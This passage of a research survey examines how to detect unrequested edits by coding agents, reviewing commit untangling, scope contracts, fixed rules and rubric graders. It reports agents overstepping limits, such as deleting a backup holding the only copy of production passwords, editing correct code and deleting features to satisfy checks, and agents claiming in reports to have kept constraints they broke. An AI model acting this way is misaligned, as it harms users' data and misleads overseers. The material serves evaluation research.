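On the retry patch, this algorithm would probably group the log call with the retry loop, because they are a few lines apart and both use the request's URL. The user asked only for the loop. The notes file, the manifest entry and the new timeout would not appear in any group, because none of them adds or deletes a function or a call.

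The correct way to separate real tangled changes isn't known, so Herzig and Zeller mixed single-purpose changes together and measured how many operations the algorithm put in the right group. It was right for about 79% of operations when they mixed two changes, 66% for three and 58% for four. They also gave it the correct number of groups, which a reviewer wouldn't know. A random split into two equal groups would get about half right. No algorithm can always tell whether two changes are unrelated, because that would mean solving the halting problem, which is provably impossible.

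More recent methods use language models to guess the purpose of each edit. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atomizer*, give an example of why position and shared variables are not enough. In a real commit to a C project, one edit corrected the type of a variable and another corrected a misspelled function name. Both edits involved the same variable, so a method that relies on shared variables would group them, although they fix different problems.

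Atomizer parses the diff, links changed statements that depend on one another, and adds the unchanged lines needed to understand them. A language model then describes what each set of edits does and why. One agent groups the edits by purpose, and another sends back any that don't fit their group. On artificially tangled C# changes, Atomizer put 57.0% of changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for the best earlier method and 28.3% for Herzig's. These figures aren't comparable with the 79% above because the data and the measure differ.

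Zhu and colleagues also report 96.7% accuracy, but that measure includes unchanged statements. In their example, a commit has 95 unchanged statements and 5 changed ones. A method that places only three of the five changed statements correctly still scores 98%.

The best grouping methods are no longer fixed rules. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) found that even a single language model with no special design grouped edits more accurately overall than earlier purpose-built methods. However, a model may group the same diff differently on another run.

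A fixed check can still catch some of a model's mistakes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that changes a logging level and also switches a program's default storage from "local" to "sqlite". The switch takes two edits, one to the list of available options and one to the default. If a tool puts these edits in separate commits, the program crashes at startup after the first one, because the default names an option that isn't in the list. The paper's tool, RucTangle, has an agent propose how to group the edits into commits, then checks after each commit that the test runner can still load the project's tests. If it can't, RucTangle reorders, regroups or merges the commits.

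Jiang and colleagues tried RucTangle on 131 large patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. It split the patches into a median of eight commits, and the project loaded after every commit. With four other methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the commit sequences broke the project at some point. The number of commits doesn't show how many changes were unrequested, because the patches came from long development tasks and added a median of 350 lines, so the tasks may well have called for all eight.

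The benefit to whoever reads the diff is more certain. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which people answered questions about a tangled change more accurately when they saw it split into separate groups. A maintainer can also undo one commit and keep the others, which would be an easy way to drop the proxy rewrite from the retry patch.

### Declaring the scope in advance

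Neither a list of edits nor a set of groups shows what the user wanted. A rule whose only input is the diff can detect that the retry patch adds a dependency, but not that nobody asked for it. Like a test, it gives the same result whether or not the user asked for a 10-second timeout. An edit's purpose is also an unreliable guide to what the user wanted. Herzig and Zeller point out that if a misleading method name caused a bug, renaming the method is part of the fix, although a tool might well classify the renaming as separate refactoring.

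Supporters of fixed rules can reply that the rule needs a second input, a statement of the permitted scope written before the agent starts. For the retry request, it might be:

- edit only `client.py` and the test folder;
- add no packages;
- add no public names;
- change no default values.

A program can check all four conditions with the methods in the table. The conditions rule out the notes file, the retry library, the exported helper and the new timeout. If the user had also asked for a 10-second timeout, the last line would allow it, so the same diff would get a different result.

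The log call and the proxy branch still pass, because both are in `client.py`. Narrowing the scope to the one function that sends requests would exclude the proxy branch if it is in a different function, but not the log call, which is in the same function as the retry loop.

A list of permitted files also avoids much of the frame problem, since it puts everything else off limits without anyone having to name it. But the list can rule out edits that the request turns out to need. If the client reads status codes through a function in another file that mishandles 503, the agent can't fix that function without breaking the rule.

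Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested a version of this idea that they call a boundary contract. For each task, the contract lists which files the agent may edit, may only read, must include in the work, or must leave unchanged, using fields such as `allowed_edit_paths` and `must_not_edit`. It contains no solution code. A separate agent writes the contract using prepared notes on which files usually change together and what each common kind of change involves.

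The pilot covered 40 tasks in one company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. There were eight kinds of task, such as adding a field to a response or changing a validation rule. The same Codex-based agent attempted each task twice, once with only the request and once with both the request and the contract, which produced 80 patches. Eun and colleagues had written down the expected edits for each task and didn't show them to the agent.

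| | Request alone | Request and contract |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits, all 40 tasks | 56 | 22 |
| Extra edits, 21 tasks where both patches changed at least one of the same files | 29 | 9 |
| Extra edits, other 19 tasks | 27 | 13 |
| Expected edits missed, all 40 tasks | 62 | 34 |
| Patches that met every requirement | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The contract might have helped only by pointing the agent to the right part of the repository. The 21 tasks in the second row partly test this, because in those the agent found at least one of the same files without help. Extra edits fell by 69% there, compared with 52% in the other 19 tasks, so better navigation probably isn't the whole explanation. It could still explain some of the drop, since the agent may have read different files in the two attempts.

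This is early evidence from one repository, one agent and one attempt per condition. The reviewers judged the patches without running the full test suite. They started from a language model's draft, which a person then corrected. Some patches failed because a contract was too narrow.

The contract was also only advice, and no program rejected a patch that broke it. Extra edits fell from 56 to 22 when the agent had the contract, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining 22 an automatic check would have stopped. Writing each contract also required interpreting the request. An agent did this before the work began, whereas a grader would do it afterwards.

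### When the scope statement changes the result

A scope statement can spoil a measurement if the agent reads it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied actions that go beyond harmless requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and a backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the backup.

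Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A benchmark that included the statement would have shown almost no problem, although ordinary users rarely write one. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when Qu and colleagues also varied four other features of the scenarios, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. All three models are also well behind current ones.

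Stating the scope seems to work, which is encouraging for users. But to measure how often agents make unrequested edits, a researcher should give the scope statement to the checker and not to the agent. In the pilot by Eun and colleagues, an agent with only the request made 56 extra edits and one that had read the limits made 22, so neither figure applies to both contract users and ordinary users.

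The study by Qu and colleagues is also a good test of fixed rules with a declared scope. They decided in advance which actions were off limits in each scenario, then applied fixed rules to a record of the agent's commands and file changes. This record includes oversteps that don't appear in a diff, such as reading a password file. In a sample of 50 runs that a person also judged, the rules caught every run in which the agent overstepped, and 76% of the runs they flagged were actual oversteps. All the false alarms came from a faulty rule for one type of scenario. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where someone can list the boundaries beforehand.

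### Checking a project's own rules

Some limits apply to every request, so a project can write them down once. It might ban console output in certain code, or require a test with every new command. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) studies CodeAssure, a commercial checker that compares a pull request with these kinds of rules. For each violation, the checker gives the agent the location and the goal of the repair, but no code. It also reports if the agent has deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure.

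The study used 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times without the checker and five times with it. The five correct pull requests are most relevant here because every code edit to them was unnecessary.

| Model | Unnecessary code edits, alone | Feature deleted, alone | Any code change, with the checker |
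|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 25 runs (64%) | 0 | 0 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 | 0 of 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 5 | 0 of 25 |

Fable, the largest model, changed working code in all 25 runs and removed the new feature in five of them. With the checker, no model changed any code in 75 runs.

The two groups had different instructions, which makes the contrast less impressive. Agents working alone had to review the change and fix any problems, which may have suggested that there were some. Agents with the checker had to fix its findings, and there were none. Wynter didn't test agents that had both the broad instruction and an empty list of findings.

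In another part of the study, Haiku and Sonnet again responded to a tool's findings, this time comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic code review. Copilot commented on the pull requests that were already correct, and each model edited code in 12 of 15 runs. An agent working through a list of findings apparently stops when the list is empty, so a checker's false alarms can lead to unrequested edits.

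Real findings can have the same effect, because deleting the offending code is often the quickest way to satisfy a rule. On the 25 pull requests with defects, Fable alone removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. It did so in 17 runs when it had the checker's findings without the rule about deleted files, and in none when that rule was included. In two Python pull requests, however, a layering rule banned an import that a validation step relied on, and some agents got around the rule about deleted files by deleting the step and keeping the file. This satisfied both rules but removed the behaviour that the pull request was meant to add.

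The checker still helped overall. Counting only repairs that compiled and kept the feature, Haiku's success rate rose from 26% to 69% and Fable's from 45% to 93%. But someone had already set up the checker with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Wynter also ran nine free analysis tools with their default settings, and together they found only eight of the 31 defects. Six of those were found by building the Rust projects, where the compiler or the build settings already enforced the rule. The tools raised no false alarms on the lines that the correct pull requests changed. Several accept custom rules, which a maintainer would have to write for each project.

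## The view that a reviewer with a rubric must decide

Fixed rules can detect that the retry patch shortens the default timeout, but the diff alone doesn't show whether the user wanted that. The main argument for a reviewer, whether a person or a language model, is that a reviewer can also read the request. In the earlier example of two users with the same patch, a reviewer can accept the 10-second timeout for the user who asked for it and reject it for the other.

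A reviewer can also work out what a request requires but doesn't mention, such as a fix in another file that a list of permitted files would rule out. Reviewers can judge how much an edit matters and recognize that a log full of access tokens is far worse than a stray notes file.

Reviewers don't always agree with one another or with their own earlier decisions. A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading the diff, splits one broad judgment into several narrow ones.

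### A rubric for the retry patch

In a typical rubric, each criterion *i* describes one property that a grader can look for in the diff. It has a weight *w*ᵢ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The grader gives it a verdict *s*ᵢ, which is 1 if the diff meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the diff meets:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

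For the retry request, a reviewer who has read the client's code but not the diff might write these seven criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again, once, after a 503 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Returns the second response to the caller | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Treats other status codes as before | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Adds no package that the retry doesn't need | 2 | No | 0 |
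| Adds no public names | 2 | No | 0 |
| Keeps existing default values | 2 | No | 0 |
| Adds no files unrelated to the retry | 1 | No | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 8 |

The retry patch passes all 41 tests but scores 8 of 15 points, or 0.53. For the user who asked for a 10-second timeout, the criterion on default values would instead require that timeout, perhaps with a weight of 3. The same diff would then score 11 of 16 points, or 0.69.

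The rubric's author didn't think of logging or proxies, so the log line and the rewritten proxy branch lose no points. A diff with the retry loop and only those two extra edits would score 15 out of 15, even though it leaks access tokens.

The other weakness is that an empty diff scores 0.60, more than the retry patch. It earns no points for retrying, but it gets 9 points for leaving other status codes alone and adding no packages, names, files or new defaults. One remedy is to make some criteria blockers, so that failing any of them sets the score to zero. If the two retry criteria are blockers, the empty diff scores 0, and if the criterion on packages is also a blocker, the retry patch also scores 0.

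### Criteria written by an agent

Writing a rubric by hand for every request takes time. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the job to an agent. The team works at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and benchmarks for AI models. Their agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the project as it was before the fix and writes criteria under four headings, or axes:

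- File change: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale, change dependencies without need or alter the public interface.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended, as far as a reader can tell.

A second model, GPT-5, then grades each patch from the issue text, the diff and the rubric, without running any code.

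The file-change and integrity axes both deal with scope. Under the file-change instructions, the agent should "penalize unrelated file churn" and favour minimal diffs. For a fix to a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent's criteria included adding no unnecessary imports or dependencies to the affected file, leaving a parent class unchanged and keeping a public function's parameters the same. Similar criteria for the HTTP client would catch the retry library and the exported helper.

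An agent writes more specific criteria when it has read the project. In tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, a model that saw only the issue text wrote vague criteria, such as one requiring a patch to target the right "code paths" without naming them. The agent that explored the project named the class and method to change.

They used the scores to choose the best of 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. With patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, choosing at random solved 39.6% of tasks, choosing by rubric score solved 54.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. When the rubrics were written without access to the project, the share of tasks solved was 1.4 percentage points lower.

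Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method to measure patches as well as rank them. They work at Faros AI, the developer analytics company mentioned earlier. They kept the four axes and the scoring formula, but changed how the agent writes the rubric:

1. The agent gets a copy of the project from just before the fix, without its version history, so it can't look up the developer's patch (the reference patch).
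2. The only thing it learns about that patch is its length. If the patch has *L* changed lines, the agent aims for *N* = min(60, round(8 + *L*/12)) criteria. A 24-line patch gives a target of 10.
3. It has to write criteria that any correct solution can meet, so it avoids requiring a particular function name or location unless the issue does.
4. Criteria about adding tests or updating a changelog get the lowest weight.

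The judge is given the criteria without their weights or axes, so that it can't treat some as more important than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.4 graded the patches. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents and grading a patch about half a cent, which is cheap enough to do for every pull request. However, developers who want a rubric before any fix exists need another way to set the rubric's length.

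### Why agreement with tests says little about scope

Both teams compared rubric scores with test results. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests scores higher than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Raghavendra and colleagues report 0.886. Gerek and colleagues report an average of 0.826 across 400 tasks, comparing patches only with others for the same task. The figures come from different patches and comparisons, so they don't show which rubrics are better.

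Neither figure shows how well the rubrics detect unrequested edits that the tests miss. If a judge correctly marks down a passing patch for adding an unused package, its agreement with the tests goes down. The results that Gerek and colleagues give for each axis illustrate the problem:

| Axis | AUROC against test results |
|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment | 0.766 |
| Runtime | 0.760 |
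| Integrity | 0.583 |

The integrity axis, which includes unneeded dependencies and changes to the public interface, barely predicts whether a patch passes. Gerek and colleagues explain that a patch can avoid all of these problems without fixing the issue, as the empty diff does in the retry example. Test results therefore can't show whether the judge's integrity verdicts are right, so the 0.583 doesn't mean they are wrong.

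The file-change axis does better, but it covers both whether a patch edits the right place and whether it edits anything else. Editing the right place could alone account for much of the axis's agreement with tests.

Cases where the rubric and the tests disagree are more informative. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine disagreements in a sample of 100 tasks. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, it rated 54% of the failed criteria useful. The rest were not, for example because they required one particular fix. Some useful criteria caught "scope creep", which covers extra files, debugging code and unrelated refactoring, but most often they concerned a missed cause or an unhandled edge case. These results depend on GPT-5's labels, which treated the developer's patch and tests as the correct answer.

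In the same study, patches that passed the tests scored almost perfectly on spec alignment and integrity but still lost points on file change. Those lost points don't necessarily mean that the patches contained many extra edits, because the developers' own patches also tended to lose points there. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, the developers' patches averaged 0.750 on file change, their lowest score on any axis. Agents' passing patches averaged 0.793 if they resembled the developer's patch and 0.680 if they didn't, so some of the apparent penalty for extra edits is probably a penalty for fixing the bug in a different place.

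Individual cases show both the strengths and the weaknesses of the rubrics. The task in one Django issue was to stop a model's default sort fields from affecting how a database query groups its results. An agent's patch also did this to sort fields that a caller had chosen explicitly, which nobody had requested. The patch passed all the benchmark's tests, but the judge failed it on a rubric criterion that protected explicit sorting. It scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the developer's patch. However, most of that gap came from other criteria, some of which required the developer's own method or received a wrong verdict.

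In another Django task, 13 of 15 agents' patches extended the same error handler. The nine that edited only the handler's file scored 1.0, and the four that also edited other files scored 0.909. The extra edits apparently lowered the score by less than a tenth.

### Criteria written by maintainers

A project's maintainers know better than an outside agent what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers write the rubrics. More than 20 developers wrote 150 tasks for the 36 open-source projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents.

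FrontierCode combines several kinds of check. Ordinary tests cover behaviour, shell commands run the project's style checks, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. The scope criteria can include three types of limit:

- File limits specify which files the agent may change, may not change or must delete. They could rule out the notes file in the retry patch.
- Size limits cap the number of changed lines, added lines or changed files.
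- Semantic limits have a model check where or what kind of change the agent made, such as whether it stayed inside one function. They could rule out the proxy rewrite.

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion a diff must meet for them to merge it, and a scope limit can be one. A diff that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other diff gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. This solves the problem of the empty diff, but one badly chosen blocker can give a good patch a score of zero.

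Lu and colleagues describe several steps to catch badly chosen criteria:

1. The author of a task tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin also looks for ways to cheat.
2. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one. If it fails, the rubric is too strict.
3. The author writes four solutions intended to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric can tell them apart.
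4. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task and can send it back.

They report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. That figure covers whole solutions, with no separate result for scope. None of the steps specifically requires a correct solution padded with unrequested edits, which would most directly test the scope criteria.

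A score of zero often has nothing to do with scope. In one task, the agent has to write a logging function and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program prints the same text either way, but the maintainer had listed correct use of the function as a blocker, because a later change to the function might affect only the first line.

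Opus 4.8 scored highest on the first version, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a model's score is the average of five runs, and a run gets zero if the agent looked up a solution online. Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
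|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |

These scores combine correctness, tests, style and scope, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that over half the patches contained unrequested edits. The published figures also don't show how much of the drop between versions came from scope criteria.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also describes criteria for "thoroughness", which can require edits the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A grader who read the prompt literally would call the second fix unrequested, but the maintainer's rubric penalises an agent for leaving it out.

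The retry request could raise the same question. Suppose the client has a separate function for uploads that also gives up after a 503. One maintainer might expect the agent to add a retry there too, while another might worry that a retry would make the server store a file twice. A maintainer can settle the question in the rubric, but a grader who has only the request and the diff has to guess.

### How much maintainers disagree

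Even maintainers often reject code that their own project has already accepted. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in a March 2026 study. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written patches, all but 31 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

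The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR treats this as the highest rate an agent could reasonably reach, and divides the agents' rates by it:

adjusted rate = share of agents' patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points lower than test pass rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass.

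The adjustment depends on a sample of only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. Reviewers also worked without the project's automated checks. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so many of their rejections were probably over small points.

It would be easy to read METR's result as a rate of unrequested edits, but the study doesn't measure that. Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

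- The patch doesn't fix the issue or has bugs.
- The patch touches unrelated code and breaks it.
- The code quality is poor, for example because the code is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

The second reason applies only if an unrelated edit causes damage. A harmless extra edit would fall under code quality, along with clumsy style. METR also deleted stray debugging files before the review because nobody had told the agents to clean up. The study therefore provides little evidence about scope. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind current ones.

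The 68% is still a reason to be cautious about rubrics. If maintainers reject about a third of the patches their own projects merged, a model that disagrees with one maintainer isn't necessarily wrong.

### Model graders on scope criteria

Two studies compared model graders with human graders specifically on scope, and their results differ. *ANCHOR* (2026) benchmarks how well coding agents follow constraints. Its model judge and human graders gave the same verdict on 89.4% of 480 checklist items (Cohen's kappa 0.78). Kappa was highest, at 0.86, on items that a fixed rule could decide, including ones about dependencies and which parts of the project the agent may modify.

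In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), people and a model graded 115 patches using rubrics that human developers had revised. The human raters initially disagreed on 34 patches, nine of them over whether to accept changes that went beyond the issue. After discussion, they agreed on a verdict for every patch. The model's verdict differed from the agreed verdict on 25 patches, in nine cases because of unnecessary changes.

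The difference probably comes from how the criteria were worded. "Adds no packages" has a clear answer, while "contains no unnecessary changes" requires an opinion about what is necessary. Model graders are most reliable on the first kind, which a program could often check with less compute. They are less reliable on the second kind, even though those criteria are the main reason to have a reviewer.

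Shi and colleagues also found that the model was too lenient far more often than too strict. It accepted 22 patches that the human raters had rejected, 14 of which the raters had argued over. A team could reasonably use such a grader to reject bad patches early, but people would still need to check the patches it accepts.

Graders can also give an agent credit for acknowledging a constraint in its final report, even if the agent didn't follow it. Such cases made up 19.4% of the disagreements in *ANCHOR*, and the model judge was more lenient about them than people were. If an agent adds the retry library and then reports that it kept dependencies unchanged, a grader that reads only the diff is less likely to be misled than one that also reads the report.

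Long logs also make grading harder. Do and colleagues compared three model judges with human annotators on 200 samples. The models agreed strongly with the annotators on concrete questions, such as which files an agent had read, but had difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

### Edits that the rubric didn't foresee

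Graders can apply only the criteria that somebody wrote. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often their rubrics leave out a requirement. Reviewing the existing criteria wouldn't reveal the omissions, so experts would have to list the requirements independently and compare their lists with the rubrics.

An obvious reply is to add a general criterion such as "makes no other change that the request doesn't need". With a weight of 2, it would change the scores in the retry example as follows:

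| Diff | Original rubric | With the general criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop only | 15/15 = 1.00 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
| Retry loop, log line and proxy rewrite | 15/15 = 1.00 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| Full retry patch | 8/15 = 0.53 | 8/17 = 0.47 |
| Empty diff | 9/15 = 0.60 | 11/17 = 0.65 |

The log line and the proxy rewrite now lower the score, but the diff that leaks access tokens still scores 0.88. It would lose the same two points whether it contained one unforeseen edit or ten. Making the criterion a blocker would fix that, but then a single mistaken verdict would reduce a good patch's score to zero. The general criterion is also the kind of open question that the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues disagreed about.

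A better version has the grader go through the diff one edit at a time and decide whether it was requested, was needed to fulfill the request, or was neither. The grader then doesn't need to foresee the log line, because the diff contains it, and ends up with a list of edits to remove. The fixed rules from the last section could supply the edits to check. An agent could also do this on its own diff before submitting it.

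Another reply is to grade the same patch several times and take the majority verdict. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so a grader that misses the log line once will probably miss it again. If a grader missed the line 20% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the majority of three gradings would miss it only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). However, when Gerek and colleagues graded 400 patches five times each, all five verdicts matched for 95.2% of the criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same for 98 of 100 criteria.

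Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In one Django task, four patches made the same effective change to a setting and no other edits, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. When the judge reasoned for longer, the average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches, and Gerek and colleagues couldn't tell which amount of reasoning gave more accurate scores.

Writing a new rubric changes scores much more than repeating the grading. When the same agent wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. The variation between rubrics was about four times the variation between gradings. Extra runs are therefore more useful for writing several rubrics than for repeating the grading. If each rubric had a 30% chance of including a criterion about logging, three independent rubrics would have a 66% chance of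 including at least one (1 − 0.7³). The true chance would be lower, because the same model reading the same request will tend to overlook the same things.

The judge in both systems also receives only the issue, the diff and the criteria. The diff shows that the retry patch adds a package that none of the new code imports. But the judge can't check whether an older file already imports it, in which case the agent may have corrected a missing manifest entry.

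A judge can miss a small edit even when the diff shows the problem. An agent's patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, made the requested change but also added a badly indented line to an unrelated method. Python couldn't load the file, yet the patch scored 0.943. A syntax check would have caught the mistake.

Very large diffs may get no score. Eight patches in the study by Gerek and colleagues were too long for the judge to read. Six contained files generated by a build, and the other two included a large installation script. A rule that checks file names could have flagged the build files without reading their contents.

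## The view that most extra edits are harmless or wanted

Better tests, fixed rules and rubrics are worth the effort only if unrequested edits do harm. Many of these edits may be tests, documentation and sensible checks that the user would welcome. The best evidence for this view comes from Goel and colleagues, who analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and graded human developers' patches in the same way.

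Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, and the other 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. In the main results, every model ran inside GitHub's Copilot command-line agent.

### Reverting one block at a time

The method has five steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and check that they produce exactly the patch it submitted.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two runs with at most one unchanged line between them form a single block. A new or deleted file is also one block.
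3. Label each block as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
4. Revert one block, keep the rest of the patch, and run the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If they reject the result, the block is needed.
5. Restore that block and repeat the test with the next one.

Necessity precision (NP) is the share of blocks that the tests need:

NP = needed blocks ÷ all blocks

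The four-block date parser patch from the first section scores 1/4 because only one block, the fix, is needed to pass the tests. Without its type check and log line, it would score 1/2.

The main comparison uses only code blocks because nearly every test an agent added would otherwise count as unneeded. SWE-bench's graders reset the test files before running anything, so reverting an agent's test rarely changes the result.

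This method misses some unneeded code. A patch with a single code block always scores 1, because reverting that block brings back the original bug. Extra lines can also share a block with needed ones. If the log line in the retry patch were inside the new retry loop, the two would form one block, and the log line would count as needed.

### Mostly tests, at least for bug fixes

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's fix. But the benchmark stores developers' tests separately from their fixes, so this ratio compares models' fixes and tests with developers' fixes alone. Without test files, the ratio falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86.

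Goel and colleagues use the term "extra edits" for all test edits plus any other blocks that the tests don't need.

| Type of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

Most users probably want the tests that agents add. SWE-bench includes only pull requests that changed at least one test file, so the human developers changed tests too. Under Google's guide to small code changes, developers should include related tests in the same change. Agents' tests also catch some planted bugs that the task tests miss.

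The case for the documentation is weaker. The category includes every file whose name ends in .md or .txt, so a useful changelog entry counts the same as the stray notes in the retry patch. Goel and colleagues didn't ask users which of these they wanted.

The DeepSWE results are less reassuring than the SWE-bench ones. DeepSWE tasks ask for new features, the patches have about six times as many blocks, and most of the extra edits are code. People who use agents to build whole features will probably get more extra code than the SWE-bench figures suggest.

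### How agents' code compares with developers' code

| Average NP for code | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE | 0.797 | 0.785 |

About 11% of the code blocks in the average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified weren't needed to pass the tests. Eleven of the 18 models left less such code than the developers who wrote the original fixes, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

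The developers' score of 0.864 is consistent with the earlier figure of 33% unneeded blocks because the two are calculated differently. The 33% is a share of all developers' blocks pooled together, so long patches weigh more heavily. The 0.864 is an average over patches, half of which have only one code block and automatically score 1. About 26% of agents' code blocks were unneeded when pooled the same way. Among patches with at least two code blocks, agents still scored slightly higher, averaging about 0.75 to the developers' 0.729.

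On DeepSWE, the agents' lead over developers disappears when both are compared on the same tasks. Agents then score about half a point lower on average, out of 100. Two models are clearly worse than developers, and none is clearly better. The models that solved the most DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so more capable models won't necessarily write tidier patches.

### Probing the unneeded blocks

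To find out what the unneeded blocks do, Goel and colleagues used the comparison scripts mentioned earlier, which they call probes:

1. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the issue and sees what reverting the block would change. It sees neither the task tests nor the developer's patch.
2. It writes several calls that might give different results with and without the block.
3. The calls run on three versions of the project: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch.
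4. If the first two versions give different results, the block changes behaviour. The third version shows whether the developer's patch makes the same change.

Suppose the type check in the date parser returns nothing when the input is a number, instead of raising an error as the parser did before. A probe passes in the number 5. The agent's full patch returns nothing, but the version without the type check and the developer's patch raise an error. The type check has therefore changed behaviour in a way that the developer's patch didn't.

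As a check on the method, Goel and colleagues also probed 112 blocks that the tests did need, and the probes detected a change in all of them. The results for 3,559 unneeded blocks were:

| How the developer's patch behaves | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Like the agent's patch with the block | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Like the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Like one on some probes and the other on others | 133 | 3.7% |
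| Like neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| The probes found no effect from the block | 408 | 11.5% |

Of the unneeded blocks, 89% changed behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error on unusual inputs. This is strong evidence against the idea that most extra code has no effect. But it doesn't show that the changes were bad, since a check for invalid input may be an improvement.

The blocks in the second row are the most likely to be unrequested changes. There are 1,586 of them, about one for every four successful patches, though some patches contain several. At that rate, a user can see many clean patches in a row, but the changes still matter to a team that merges hundreds of patches a week.

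### Why the agents' lead becomes a deficit

Goel and colleagues also graded the patches with a stricter oracle, which counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it or if the developer's patch makes the same change in behaviour. The agents' average rises from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

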